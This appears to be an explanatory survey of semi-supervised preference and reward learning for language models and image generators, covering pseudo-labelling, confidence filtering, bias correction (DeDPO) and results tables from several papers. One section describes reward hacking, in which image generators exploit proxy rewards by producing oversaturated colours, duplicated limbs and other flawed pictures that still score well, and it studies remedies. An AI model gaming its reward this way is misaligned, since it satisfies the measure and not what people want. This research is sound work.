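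A larger model, Qwen3-32B, judges much of the work, such as whether the document can answer each question, and these rewards need no label. Another reward checks whether the answers lead to the correct verdict. For unlabeled claims, the method treats the majority verdict among eight attempts as correct, without filtering any out. This is riskier than in mathematics, where wrong answers that differ from a wrong majority still correctly receive a reward of zero. Here there are only two possible verdicts, so a wrong majority reverses nearly every reward that depends on it.

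Even so, labels for 10 percent of the 5,464 training claims were almost enough:

| Method | Nine familiar benchmarks | Two new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 83.7 | 63.7 |
| Untrained model, step-by-step prompt | 83.3 | 68.5 |
| 10% labels | 84.6 | 69.7 |
| All labels | 86.3 | 69.8 |

The scores are balanced accuracy, which gives supported and refuted claims equal weight. The untrained model was already so good that labels could improve it only a little. On the familiar benchmarks, training with 10 percent of the labels achieved only about a third of the gain from full supervision. On the new benchmarks, it achieved nearly all of the gain, but a step-by-step prompt alone had produced most of it.

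The method also needed more than 10 percent of the labels. Roy Dipta and colleagues selected the training claims from about 155,000 labeled ones. They kept claims for which an existing fact-checker gave the correct verdict a probability between 0.3 and 0.8, then balanced the numbers of supported and refuted claims. Both steps require the correct verdicts, so a developer couldn't choose claims this way in a new field without labels.

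### What does one more label buy?

When labels are used only for direct training, adding more soon helps less. In the TraPO experiments, going from 1,000 to 4,000 labeled problems raised the average mathematics score by 3.7 points. The next 41,000 labels added only 2.4 points, if the 45,000-label score, which comes from another paper, is comparable.

Labels already used for training can also filter pseudo-labels without extra annotation. With 1,000 labels, adding 3,000 unlabeled problems through TraPO's filter raised the score by 3.2 points, almost as much as adding the same problems with labels. The benefit depends on how well the model learns from labels. Yang and colleagues observed that when labeled training barely improves a model, as with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the labels are also a poor guide to the unlabeled data.

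Choosing which problems to label can improve results further, though the best evidence comes from a method that is impractical because it requires the true CAG of every problem. Wang and colleagues used those values to label the top 20 percent of problems by CAG and used majority answers for the rest. Compared with random labeling, this gained 4.1 points on Qwen3-8B-Base and 2.8 on Qwen3-4B-Base, but nothing on the 1.7-billion-parameter model. CARE has to estimate CAG, yet it beat this method on all four models, probably because it discarded doubtful votes instead of training on them. Much of CARE's advantage over random labeling therefore comes from filtering.

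Labels can also calibrate an outside judge. *Range-GRPO* (2026) uses a small labeled set to turn an AI judge's scores for unlabeled outputs into ranges that reflect each score's uncertainty.

### Can unlabeled problems beat full supervision?

A correct majority answer gives the same reward as the known answer, and a wrong one gives a worse reward. Replacing known answers with votes therefore shouldn't improve training, unless the recorded answers contain errors that the votes avoid. When Yang and colleagues compared TraPO with full supervision on the same number of problems, full supervision usually won:

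| Model and training problems | Labels for TraPO | TraPO | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 4,000 in mathematics | 1,000 | 42.6 | 43.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 8,000 from DeepMath | 2,000 | 38.7 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 2,000, half outside mathematics | 1,000 | 41.0 | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, same mixture | 1,000 | 45.3 | 47.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, same mixture | 1,000 | 20.7 | 20.2 |

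A semi-supervised run can outperform a fully supervised one for reasons other than label quality. The filter removes problems on which the model's answers look unreliable, so the remaining problems may be of a more useful difficulty. With fewer problems, a run of the same length also repeats each one more often. GeoMin's fully supervised model was trained with standard GRPO, without the tripled advantages for confusing problems. That weighting needs only labels, so it could have helped the fully supervised model too.

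Tuning is another possible explanation. With the same 1,000 labels, TraPO's average ranged from 38.5 to 43.1 percent depending on its selection share, threshold and warm-up length. A new method whose developers have tried many settings has an advantage over a baseline with default settings, especially if they compare settings on the tests they use for the final results.

To rule out these explanations, researchers could train a second model on the problems the filter selected, using the known answers and keeping the weighting and number of updates the same. They would need to tune both runs equally on separate validation problems and repeat them with several random seeds. If the second model did as well or better, the improvement would be due to the choice of problems or the weighting. For GeoMin, a simpler test would be to apply its weighting to the fully labeled data.

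## Can a small set of human preferences label a much larger one?

A program can check the answer to a math problem, but not whether a summary is good or a picture is attractive. Majority voting doesn't help either, because two good summaries rarely match. For these tasks, developers can train a model on a few human comparisons and have it label many more pairs. The extra labels often improve the final model, but they pass on the labeling model's mistakes. Developers can use the human labels to correct for these mistakes, although the correction has limits.

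### Label, filter and retrain

He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, use a language model as the labeler. It reads a prompt and two responses, A and B, and gives the probability that each is better. Their method, SSRM, works in a loop:

1. Train the model on the labeled pairs.
2. Have it pick the better response in every unlabeled pair.
3. Keep the picks to which it assigns a probability of at least 0.8.
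4. Train it on the labeled pairs and the kept pairs together, then return to step 2.

The researchers took about 700,000 comparisons from eight public datasets and hid most of the labels. They measured accuracy on RewardBench, a test with 2,985 pairs of better and worse responses:

| Model | Share labeled | Labeled pairs only | After three rounds | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1/16 | 68.8 | 84.2 | 86.2 |
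| Gemma-2B | 1/4 | 52.4 | 62.5 | 65.8 |

The loop closed most of the gap to full supervision for both models. But one-sixteenth of the data is still about 44,000 comparisons, which would cost about $44,000 at a dollar each.

The better reward model also led to a better policy. He et al. used Gemma reward models to label pairs and trained a pretrained Gemma-2B on those labels with DPO. Labels from the reward model before self-training raised the policy's score on MT-Bench, a chatbot test that GPT-4 grades out of 10, from 1.41 to 1.76. Labels from the self-trained reward model raised it to 2.29.

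The filter in step 3 is essential because, as He et al. note, training on every pseudo-label would not improve the model. A likely reason is that each pseudo-label records a choice the model already makes, so none of them would correct it. With the filter, the model trains only on the pairs it labels confidently, which can change its choices on the pairs left out.

### Confirmation bias

A model that trains on its own labels can become more certain of its mistakes, which researchers call confirmation bias. Suppose the model wrongly gives response A an 85 percent chance of being better than response B. This is above the threshold, so the label enters the training set, and the next round of training might raise the model's confidence to 95 percent. The mistake then persists unless training on other pairs corrects it.

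Filtering by confidence works if the model is usually right when it is confident. If the model's probabilities are accurate, at least 80 percent of the labels the filter keeps are correct. He et al. found that Gemma's confidence matched its accuracy more closely after three rounds than before.

But the filter can't remove biased labels that the model assigns with high confidence. A model that has learned to favor long responses will be most confident about the pairs with the largest difference in length, so those pairs are the most likely to pass.

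In RewardBench's ordinary chat category, the better response tends to be longer, while in its hard chat category it tends to be shorter. Training on labeled pairs raised Gemma's accuracy on ordinary chat from 52.5 to 90.8 percent but lowered it on hard chat from 50.0 to 36.0 percent. Three rounds of self-training didn't fix this, leaving hard chat at 35.7 percent. A shortage of labels didn't cause the drop, since training with all the labels gave only 37.5 percent. The larger Llama model recovered on hard chat, from 40.8 to 59.2 percent over three rounds of self-training.

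### Labels from the policy's own probabilities

SSRM needs a separate reward model. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Spread Preference Annotation*, get their labels from the policy instead. DPO training makes some responses more likely and others less likely, and the size of this change acts as a reward. After DPO on a small labeled set, the policy $\pi$ writes two responses to a new prompt, and the method compares their probabilities with those under the starting model:

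$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right)$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the first response by 12 and that of the second by 4. The first response then has a $\sigma(0.8)$, or 69 percent, chance of being better, so the method labels it the winner.

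The policy trains on the new pairs with DPO and then labels the next set of prompts. To limit confirmation bias, the method softens the least confident tenth of the labels to 90 percent for the chosen response and 10 percent for the other.

Kim and colleagues started with 2,000 labeled pairs, or 3.3 percent of a public dataset called UltraFeedback, and added 58,000 unlabeled prompts over three rounds. They tested a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which an AI judge compares a model's responses to 805 instructions with GPT-4's. The main measure is a win rate adjusted for length, because AI judges tend to favor longer responses. Only the source of the new labels differed between the last three rows:

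| Source of the new labels | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None (DPO on the 2,000 pairs) | 9.0 |
| The policy, asked which response is better | 9.3 |
| PairRM, an existing reward model | 11.9 |
| The policy's probabilities | 14.4 |

Softening the doubtful labels raised the last figure to 15.4 percent. Zephyr, which was trained from the same base model on all of UltraFeedback's labels, scored 11.8 percent.

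The second row shows a version of a self-rewarding model, in which the policy judges its own responses. It did almost no better than training on the 2,000 labels alone. Kim and colleagues argue that this kind of judging works only if the model is already large and well trained.

PairRM was trained on a large set of preferences but still did worse than the policy's probabilities. Kim and colleagues suggest that PairRM's labels become less reliable as the policy's responses move away from those PairRM was trained on, whereas a policy that labels its own responses changes along with them. In a single-round test from the same starting point, the policy's probabilities gave 15.1 percent and PairRM gave 13.6 percent.

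These scores depend a lot on which pairs have labels. With three different samples of 2,000 pairs, the length-controlled win rate after two rounds ranged from 13.8 to 16.4 percent. The win rate also rose with more labels, from 10.4 percent with about 500 to 18.5 percent with about 6,000.

Some of the improvement probably came from longer responses. On Llama-3-8B, DPO on the labeled pairs alone had an ordinary win rate of 25.4 percent, which the method raised to 34.8 percent, but the length-controlled rate rose only from 24.2 to 25.0 percent.

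The labels in UltraFeedback also come from an AI judge. These experiments therefore show that a few of one AI judge's preferences can be used to label many new pairs, and that another AI judge rates the result favorably. They don't directly show that the method preserves human preferences.

### AI judges

A developer can also use a stronger outside model as a judge to compare the responses. In a 2023 study by Lee and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, this kind of feedback produced results comparable to those from human feedback. The judge doesn't learn from the policy's training data, so it avoids the feedback loop of self-training, but it has its own biases. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists known biases toward longer answers, the answer the judge reads first, and answers from models similar to the judge.

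Randomizing the order of the answers removes most of the effect of position, but not the preferences for length and for a familiar style.

### Labeling single responses

The methods described so far need two responses to each prompt, but developers often have large collections of single responses written or selected for supervised fine-tuning. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) proposes SSPO, which sorts these single responses into presumed winners and losers.

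SSPO scores a response $y$ with $|y|$ tokens by its average log-probability per token under the policy:

$$r(y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|} \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

It then fits one smooth curve to the scores of the preferred responses in the labeled pairs and another to the scores of the rejected ones, and finds the threshold $\delta$ that would misclassify the fewest responses. An unpaired response that scores above $\delta$ counts as a winner, and training raises its score with the loss $-\log\sigma(r-\delta)$. A response that scores below $\delta$ counts as a loser, and training lowers its score with the loss $-\log\sigma(\delta-r)$. The threshold moves gradually as the policy changes.

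A schedule controls how much the pseudo-labels matter. At step $\tau$, the labeled pairs have weight

$$\gamma = \max\left\{\frac{n_L}{n_L+n_U},\ e^{-\lambda\tau}\right\}$$

and the unpaired responses have weight $1-\gamma$, where $n_L$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of labeled pairs and unpaired responses. Training therefore starts almost entirely on labeled pairs. With a decay rate $\lambda$ of 0.005, their weight falls to 61 percent after 100 steps and 22 percent after 300. This gives the policy time to separate good responses from bad ones before it relies on its own labels.

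A single threshold is cruder than a comparison because it applies to all prompts at once, while comparing two responses to the same prompt cancels out anything that depends only on the prompt. A response could score above the threshold just because its format makes its words easy to predict. The score is also the policy's own probability, so SSPO rewards responses to which the policy already assigns high probability, which risks confirmation bias.

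### What SSPO's guarantee requires

Lee and colleagues support the threshold with a theorem. Let $\sigma$ now stand for the spread (standard deviation) of the scores, the same for preferred and rejected responses, and suppose that extreme scores are as rare as under a bell curve. Let $t_1$ be the distance from the average rejected score up to the threshold, and $t_2$ the distance from the threshold up to the average preferred score. With $n$ labeled pairs, the threshold separates all preferred responses from all rejected ones with probability at least $1-\alpha$ if

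$$n\left(e^{-t_1^2/2\sigma^2} + e^{-t_2^2/2\sigma^2}\right) \le \alpha$$

For 600 pairs and 95 percent confidence, the smallest total distance has the threshold halfway between the averages. Each distance must then satisfy $1{,}200\,e^{-t^2/2\sigma^2} \le 0.05$, so

$$t \ge \sigma\sqrt{2\log 24{,}000} \approx 4.5\,\sigma$$

The two averages would have to be about nine standard deviations apart. Even an exact calculation for bell curves requires almost eight.

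Real scores overlap far more than this. If a model ranks 80 percent of pairs correctly and the two scores in a pair are independent, the average scores of preferred and rejected responses are about 1.2 standard deviations apart. The best threshold then mislabels about 27 percent of responses. Lee and colleagues' plots show heavy overlap early in training. When scores overlap, there is still a threshold that makes the fewest mistakes, but the theorem does not limit how many mistakes it makes, so the case for SSPO depends on experiments.

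### SSPO with 1 percent of the labels

Lee and colleagues trained on 1 percent of UltraFeedback (611 pairs) or 10 percent (6,113 pairs). SSPO also used 20,786 single responses from UltraChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. These are the length-controlled win rates for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model:

| Method | 1% of labels | 10% of labels |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 17.0 | 18.0 |
| Spread Preference Annotation | 18.2 | 19.1 |
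| DPO plus imitation of every UltraChat response | 26.5 | 29.5 |
| SSPO | 26.7 | 30.0 |

With 1 percent of the labels, SSPO beat every method that used 10 percent of the labels but no UltraChat responses. Nearly all of this advantage came from the extra text, since treating every UltraChat response as a good example gave almost the same result (third row). The difference of 0.2 points is well within the noise of a test with 805 prompts, so sorting the responses into winners and losers added little.

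The advantage also depended on the model. With Llama-3-8B, SSPO scored 14.8 percent using 1 percent of the labels, below the 16.7 percent that the best competing method scored using 10 percent.

### Why mixing labels shifts the model's taste

A developer can combine human labels and pseudo-labels in one training set. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) explains why this goes wrong when the pseudo-labeler makes systematic errors. In its example, Qwen2.5-VL, a model that takes images and text as input, tends to favor coherent content and consistent style, whereas people give more weight to photographic realism.

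Let $p$ be the probability that the image generator's own DPO scores assign to the first image in a pair being better. Let $z$ be the human label, 1 if the person preferred the first image and 0 otherwise, and let $\hat g$ be the pseudo-label, which can be any number from 0 to 1. The DPO loss for a target $z$ is

$$\ell(p, z) = -z\log p - (1-z)\log(1-p)$$

Simple mixing minimizes

$$L_{\text{mix}} = \underset{\text{labeled}}{\text{mean}}\ \ell(p, z) + \underset{\text{unlabeled}}{\text{mean}}\ \ell(p, \hat g)$$

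Suppose that for a certain kind of pair, 80 percent of people prefer the realistic image, but the labeler gives it only a 0.3 chance of being better. The loss is lowest when $p$ equals the average target, which is $(0.8+0.3)/2 = 0.55$. The model therefore learns only a slight preference for the realistic image, although people strongly prefer it. More pseudo-labels wouldn't help, because their average would still be 0.3.

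### The correction

Debiased DPO, or DeDPO, uses pseudo-labels for every pair, including those that people have labeled. It then measures the difference that the human labels make and adds it back:

$$L_{\text{DeDPO}} = \underset{\text{all}}{\text{mean}}\ \ell(p, \hat g) + \underset{\text{labeled}}{\text{mean}}\left[\ell(p, z) - \ell(p, \hat g)\right]$$

To see why this works, rearrange the terms:

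$$L_{\text{DeDPO}} = \underset{\text{labeled}}{\text{mean}}\ \ell(p, z) + \left[\underset{\text{all}}{\text{mean}}\ \ell(p, \hat g) - \underset{\text{labeled}}{\text{mean}}\ \ell(p, \hat g)\right]$$

If the labeled pairs are a random sample of all the pairs, the two terms in the brackets have the same expected value and cancel on average. The expected loss is then the same as if people had labeled every pair, no matter how bad the labeler is.

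The loss is linear in its target, so DeDPO is equivalent to ordinary training with altered targets. An unlabeled pair keeps its pseudo-label, while a labeled pair gets

$$\hat w = \hat g + \frac{n_l+n_u}{n_l}\,(z - \hat g)$$

where $n_l$ and $n_u$ are the numbers of labeled and unlabeled pairs. If people label one pair in four, the multiplier is 4. For a pseudo-label of 0.3 and a human label of 1, the target is $0.3 + 4 \times 0.7 = 3.1$. These are the targets in the earlier example:

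| Kind of pair | Share of all pairs | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled, person preferred the realistic image | 20% | 3.1 |
| Labeled, person preferred the other image | 5% | −0.9 |
| Unlabeled | 75% | 0.3 |

The average target is $0.20 \times 3.1 - 0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0.3 = 0.8$, which is the true human preference.

The target of 3.1, which is not a probability, gives the labeled pair a larger gradient to offset the unlabeled pairs whose gradients point the wrong way. The size of the gradient with respect to the model's score is the target minus $p$, so at $p = 0.5$ it is 2.6, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary human label. It also never reaches zero, because $p$ can't exceed 1. A model flexible enough to memorize its labeled pairs could therefore keep lowering its loss on them forever, which is a more extreme form of DPO's problem with pairs labeled once.

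In their experiments, Pham and colleagues filled half of every batch with human-labeled pairs. This lowers the multiplier to 2 and the target in the example to 1.7, but the average target stays at 0.8 because the labeled pairs appear more often.

They also prove that when the chance of a pair having a human label is known, a biased labeler doesn't stop the model from approaching the best solution as the data grows. But the proof assumes a fixed labeled share, and its error bound loosens as that share shrinks, so it doesn't show that adding unlabeled pairs to a fixed set of human labels will help.

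### When the human pairs come from another model

The cancellation fails if the labeled pairs differ systematically from the rest, for example because people compared responses from an older model. Xia and colleagues apply the same correction to text and handle this case by weighting each labeled pair. The weight is the probability that the current model would write both responses, divided by the probability that the older model would.

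These weights can vary greatly for long texts. If every token in two 200-token responses is 1 percent more likely under the current model, the pair's weight is $1.01^{400}$, or more than 50. A few pairs could then dominate the correction. Xia and colleagues report that their methods did better than simple mixing on sentiment, summarization and dialogue tasks, and nearly as well as training with only clean labels, though some of these tests used a model in place of people.

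### Results on images

Pham and colleagues took 5,000 image pairs from each of two collections of human preferences, Pick-a-Pic and HPDv2. They kept the human labels on 1,250 pairs and had Qwen2.5-VL label the other 3,750. They then fine-tuned two image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL, and scored pictures for 1,632 new prompts with reward models trained on human preferences. These are the results for Pick-a-Pic:

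| Training labels | SD 1.5, PickScore | SD 1.5, HPSv3 | SDXL, PickScore | SDXL, HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 4.99 | 22.57 | 6.53 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 pseudo, mixed | 21.71 | 5.07 | 22.61 | 6.71 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 pseudo, DeDPO | 21.91 | 5.19 | 22.83 | 6.99 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 5.15 | 22.84 | 7.01 |

With a quarter of the human labels, DeDPO matched full supervision on both measures. The differences between methods look small, but PickScore varied by less than 0.02 across 15 random seeds. Results were less favorable on a third measure, how often each method produced the image with the highest ImageReward score. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the correction closed only 39 percent of the gap between mixing and full supervision on this measure.

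The gains on HPDv2 were much smaller, at 0.02 to 0.03 points of PickScore over simple mixing. Qwen's labels agreed with people's on about 93 percent of those pairs, compared with 83 percent on Pick-a-Pic, so there was less bias to correct. More human labels would also have helped little, since Stable Diffusion 1.5 had the same PickScore with 1,250 as with 5,000.

The researchers had used PickScore to select the 5,000 pairs, so they repeated the test with a random selection from Pick-a-Pic. DeDPO still beat mixing on Stable Diffusion 1.5, by 21.75 to 21.69, and matched full supervision. Selecting pairs with PickScore also relies on extra human labels, because PickScore was trained on a large set of human preferences that a developer with only 1,250 labels wouldn't have.

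About 20 people then compared images without knowing which model had made them. Leaving out ties, they preferred DeDPO's images to those from simple mixing 54.1 percent of the time overall, and 57.3 percent of the time for visual quality. But they preferred the fully supervised model's images to DeDPO's 54.0 percent of the time.

Adding more pseudo-labels brought little improvement. With 1,250 human labels, DeDPO improved slightly as the unlabeled set grew to 38,800 pairs, then got worse at 98,800. The added pairs were of lower quality, and results also got worse when every pair had a human label.

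DeDPO corrects the pseudo-labels toward the human labels, so it inherits any problems in the human labels. *Learning from Noisy Preferences* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that one overall choice between two images hides conflicts, such as when one is more beautiful and the other follows the prompt better. Its method keeps the original labels only for pairs on which several reward models agree, and uses the image generator itself to relabel the rest.

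### When the correction weakens

The correction has an expected error of zero, but with few labels the actual error can be large. A bias that affects every prompt is easy to measure with 1,250 labels. If a bias affects only 1 percent of prompts, only about 12 of those labels fall on affected prompts, and an estimate from 12 labels like those in the example has a standard error of about 0.12. For this reason, Pham and colleagues expect less benefit when the labeler's errors differ from pair to pair, and they don't claim that the correction is always harmless.

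One test suggests that DeDPO can do worse with inaccurate pseudo-labels than with none. With a random half of the pseudo-labels flipped, DeDPO scored 21.65 on Stable Diffusion 1.5. That was better than mixing, which scored 21.56, but worse than using only the 1,250 human labels, which scored 21.76.

The correction also requires a labeler that was not trained on the same human labels. If a labeler has memorized those labels and gives 0.98 to every image that a person preferred, the altered target is $0.98 + 4 \times 0.02 = 1.06$, so there is almost no correction. The labeler might still be wrong on 30 percent of new pairs, but its errors would no longer show up on the labeled pairs.

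Pham and colleagues saw signs of this when the image generator labeled pairs for its own training. The correction raised PickScore only from 21.79 to 21.84, but from 21.71 to 21.91 when Qwen supplied the labels. A developer who has to train a labeler could split the human labels in half, train one labeler on each half, and use each to predict the labels in the other half. The differences would reflect mistakes on pairs the labeler hasn't seen, but each labeler would learn from only half as many labels.

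## How few human ratings can an image generator learn from?

A few hundred ratings from one person can make an image generator follow a particular prompt much more reliably. Improving it across many prompts has usually taken thousands of ratings or more. Even a reward based on a large set of human preferences can lead a generator to produce flawed pictures that score well.

### What reward hacking looks like in a picture

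Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, fine-tuned an image generator called Janus-Pro with several common rewards and compared the flaws that each produced:

| Reward | What it measures | Typical flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Human Preference Score (HPS) | Appeal, learned from people's choices between images | Unrealistic, oversaturated colors; weaker match to the prompt |
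| Grounding DINO | Whether an object detector finds the requested objects | Plain, object-centered scenes; less variety and realism |
| ORM | Whether a model that reads images and text finds a match with the prompt | Much the same as for Grounding DINO |
| HPS and Grounding DINO together | Both appeal and objects | Milder, but the colors are still unrealistic |

Training usually improved the measures closest to the reward and worsened the others. The HPS run began to collapse shortly after step 1,200 of about 3,000. Combining two rewards gave steadier but smaller gains.

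All four settings also produced structural errors, such as misshapen tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why, the researchers collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with visible artifacts, and checked which the reward models scored higher. HPS scored the clean image higher in 53 percent of pairs, barely better than chance. Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 143 of the pairs, and training doesn't discourage errors that don't lower the reward.

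### A reward built from about 200 labeled images

As a remedy, Hong and colleagues built an extra reward, ArtifactReward, from about 200 generated images people had labeled as clean or flawed. They used the labels to improve the question they put to Qwen2.5-VL, the model that labeled image pairs for Debiased DPO, rather than train a new network on so few.

The first version simply asked whether the image contained unrealistic artifacts. In each round, an automatic procedure took examples that the model had misjudged, generated new wordings based on those mistakes, and kept the wordings that best predicted the human labels. The final version mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and tells the model to ignore deliberate artistic effects. The reward is the probability of the answer "no", out of the two allowed answers:

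$$r = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

ArtifactReward was 80 percent accurate on the 202 pairs, compared with 68 percent for ImageReward, the best existing reward model. The 80 percent figure is too high if the pairs overlap with the images used to tune the question.

The more important test is what happens when a generator trains on it. These are scores from GPT-4o, between 0 and 1, for the 7-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro:

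| Training reward | Match with prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

HPS made the pictures more attractive but less realistic. Adding ArtifactReward raised realism above its original level but removed most of the aesthetic gain. The smaller, 1-billion-parameter version started with much lower scores, and HPS alone improved it on all three measures, so an imperfect reward may harm a weak generator less.

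The reward and the judge in this test are both AI models, so they could miss the same flaws. So few labels were probably enough because Qwen2.5-VL had already learned a lot about what hands and rackets look like, so the labels only had to specify which errors matter.

### Lost variety

A generator can also converge on a single style. In *ImageReFL*, Sorokin, Nakhodnov and colleagues (2025) studied this in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL using ReFL, a method that calculates how a small change in the generator's last denoising step would change the reward. ReFL is more direct than reinforcement learning, but it maximizes the same kind of proxy reward. As training on HPS progressed, the generator produced increasingly similar faces and put the same spots of light in the background.

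Sorokin and colleagues' first remedy needs no further training. A diffusion model determines the composition, background and poses early in the denoising process, so they use the original model for the early steps and the fine-tuned model for the rest. Switching later preserves more variety but leaves the fine-tuned model fewer steps to improve the picture.

ImageReFL therefore trains the model specifically for the last steps. It adds noise to a real photograph, has the model remove the noise, and rewards the result. To prevent overfitting, it also uses the ordinary diffusion training loss, and every fourth training step generates a complete image from noise. These are the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPS as the reward:

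| Method | Steps by the fine-tuned model, out of 40 | HPS | Variety for the same prompt | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFL | 40 | 37.8 | 0.172 | 48.4 |
| ReFL with a handover | 30 | 36.8 | 0.220 | 39.8 |
| ImageReFL | 10 | 37.0 | 0.220 | 39.9 |

FID measures how much the generated images differ, as a group, from real ones, so lower is better. In a study, 20 participants found ImageReFL's images more varied than ReFL's in 69 to 77 percent of comparisons, depending on the generator and reward. They also found ImageReFL's images more attractive in three of the four settings, but slightly less attractive in the one shown in the table.

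### The first label budgets

For *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback* (2023), Lee, Liu and colleagues had people label about 27,000 images from Stable Diffusion as good or bad matches to their prompts. The 2,700 prompts specified object counts, colors and backgrounds, such as two green dogs on a table.

The researchers got additional training data from these labels without collecting more. If people had approved an image for "red dog", a script generated false alternatives such as "green dog", and the reward model also learned to pick out the true prompt. This made it more accurate, but it still predicted only about 80 percent of people's choices on prompts with new objects. Accuracy fell when the researchers halved the number of labeled images per prompt.

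To fine-tune the generator, they had it imitate its own earlier images, with more weight on those that the reward model scored highly. Training on the human-labeled images alone caused obvious overfitting:

| Images used for fine-tuning | FID | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 14.0 | 0.43 |
| Human-labeled | 26.6 | 0.69 |
| Human-labeled and 16,000 unlabeled | 21.0 | 0.79 |
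| Both, plus images from the original training data | 16.8 | 0.79 |

Only the reward model had scored the unlabeled images, so its scores served as pseudo-labels. Using these images improved the proxy reward and restored some of the lost image quality, although FID remained worse than before fine-tuning.

Much of the benefit was available without fine-tuning. When Lee and colleagues generated 16 images with the original model and kept the four with the highest scores, raters saw a large improvement in how well images matched the prompt and no loss of quality. In a direct comparison of how well images matched the prompt, clear majorities of raters preferred the fine-tuned model's images for 20 percent of prompts and the selected images for 10 percent. On image quality, they preferred the selected images for 20 percent of prompts and the fine-tuned model's images for 3 percent. A developer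 with few labels can therefore avoid some of the damage from fine-tuning by selecting outputs instead, but must generate more images for every request.

Fan, Watkins and colleagues, in *DPOK*, trace the loss of quality to training on a fixed set of the original model's images. They replaced this with reinforcement learning on newly generated images and added a KL penalty. The divergence between two models' finished images is too hard to compute, so they penalize an upper limit on it, the sum of the divergences at each denoising step:

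$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{finished images}) \;\le\; \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{step } t)\right]$$

Fan and colleagues report that reinforcement fine-tuning generally produced better images that matched the prompt more closely than supervised fine-tuning did. But it didn't reduce the need for human labels, because the reward came from ImageReward, a model its developers had trained in 2023 on 137,000 human comparisons.

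### Training on choices without a reward model

Large reward models capture general taste but may not cover what a particular developer wants to fix. In *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2023) adapted DPO so that a generator could learn directly from people's choices. Ordinary DPO would have to keep every denoising step of both images in a comparison in memory at once, which would take more than 100 gigabytes.

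D3PO applies the DPO loss to one denoising step at a time. It assumes that if a person prefers one finished image to another, every step that led to it was better than the corresponding step for the other image. With 20 denoising steps, one choice yields 20 training examples. The assumption is crude because two images may differ only in a detail that appeared near the end. The 20 examples also all depend on the same human judgment.

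People trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on three tasks:

- Hands: they checked 1,000 images of the prompt "1 hand" in each of five rounds, and the share of normal hands rose.
- Safety: they labeled 1,000 images in each of ten rounds, and the generator came to produce consistently safe images for the suggestive prompts used in training.
- Matching the prompt: 16 people compared pairs of images for 4,000 prompts in each of ten rounds, about 40,000 pairs in all.

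On the last task, new raters judged images for 300 prompts. They favored D3PO 55.7 percent of the time, the weighted imitation method of Lee and colleagues 18.7 percent, and the original model 14.7 percent. Simply fine-tuning on the preferred images did worst, at 11 percent.

After every round on these tasks, Yang and colleagues used the newly trained model as the reference for the next round. The penalty therefore limits how far the generator moves in each round but not over the whole run, which could matter if the ratings contain a consistent bias.

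### HERO: 512 ratings for one prompt

Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *HERO*, reduced the number of ratings by getting more information from each one. In every round, the generator produces a batch of images for a single prompt, usually 64. A person marks the good ones and chooses the best. The method then works as follows:

1. A small network learns to represent each image as a vector $e$, so that good images end up closer to the best image than bad ones do.
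2. Each image receives a reward equal to its cosine similarity to the best one:

$$r(x) = \frac{e(x)\cdot e(x_{\text{best}})}{\|e(x)\|\,\|e(x_{\text{best}})\|}$$

3. Reinforcement learning updates the generator with these rewards.
4. The next batch starts from noise close to the noise that produced the preferred images. Half of the new images start near the best image's noise, and the others near that of the good ones.

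The network in step 1 learns by comparing the best image with one good and one bad image at a time. If $S$ is the similarity to the best image, the intended loss is

$$\max\left\{0,\ S_{\text{bad}} - S_{\text{good}} + 0.5\right\}$$

(The paper prints the two similarities in the opposite order, which would push good images away from the best one.) The loss is zero once the good image's similarity is at least 0.5 higher than the other. With similarities of 0.9 and 0.6, the difference is 0.3, so the loss is 0.2 and training continues to separate them.

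The resulting rewards distinguish a nearly perfect image from a barely acceptable one, although the person gave both the same mark. On one prompt, Hiranaka and colleagues compared these rewards with a simple reward of 1 for good images and 0 for bad ones. The success rate rose from 40 to 78 percent with the simple reward and to 91 percent with the full method. Most of the gain therefore came from the basic marks, together with the choice of starting noise.

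Three people each gave 512 ratings per prompt over eight rounds. The table shows average success rates in percent:

| Prompt (shortened) | Original model | Prompt rewritten by GPT-4 | DreamBooth | PickScore reward | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One blue rose in a vase | 35.4 | 47.9 | 47.9 | 71.0 | 80.7 |
| Black cat inside a cardboard box | 42.2 | 36.5 | 45.3 | 55.5 | 75.0 |
| Narcissus and its reflection | 40.6 | 27.6 | 85.4 | 61.5 | 91.2 |
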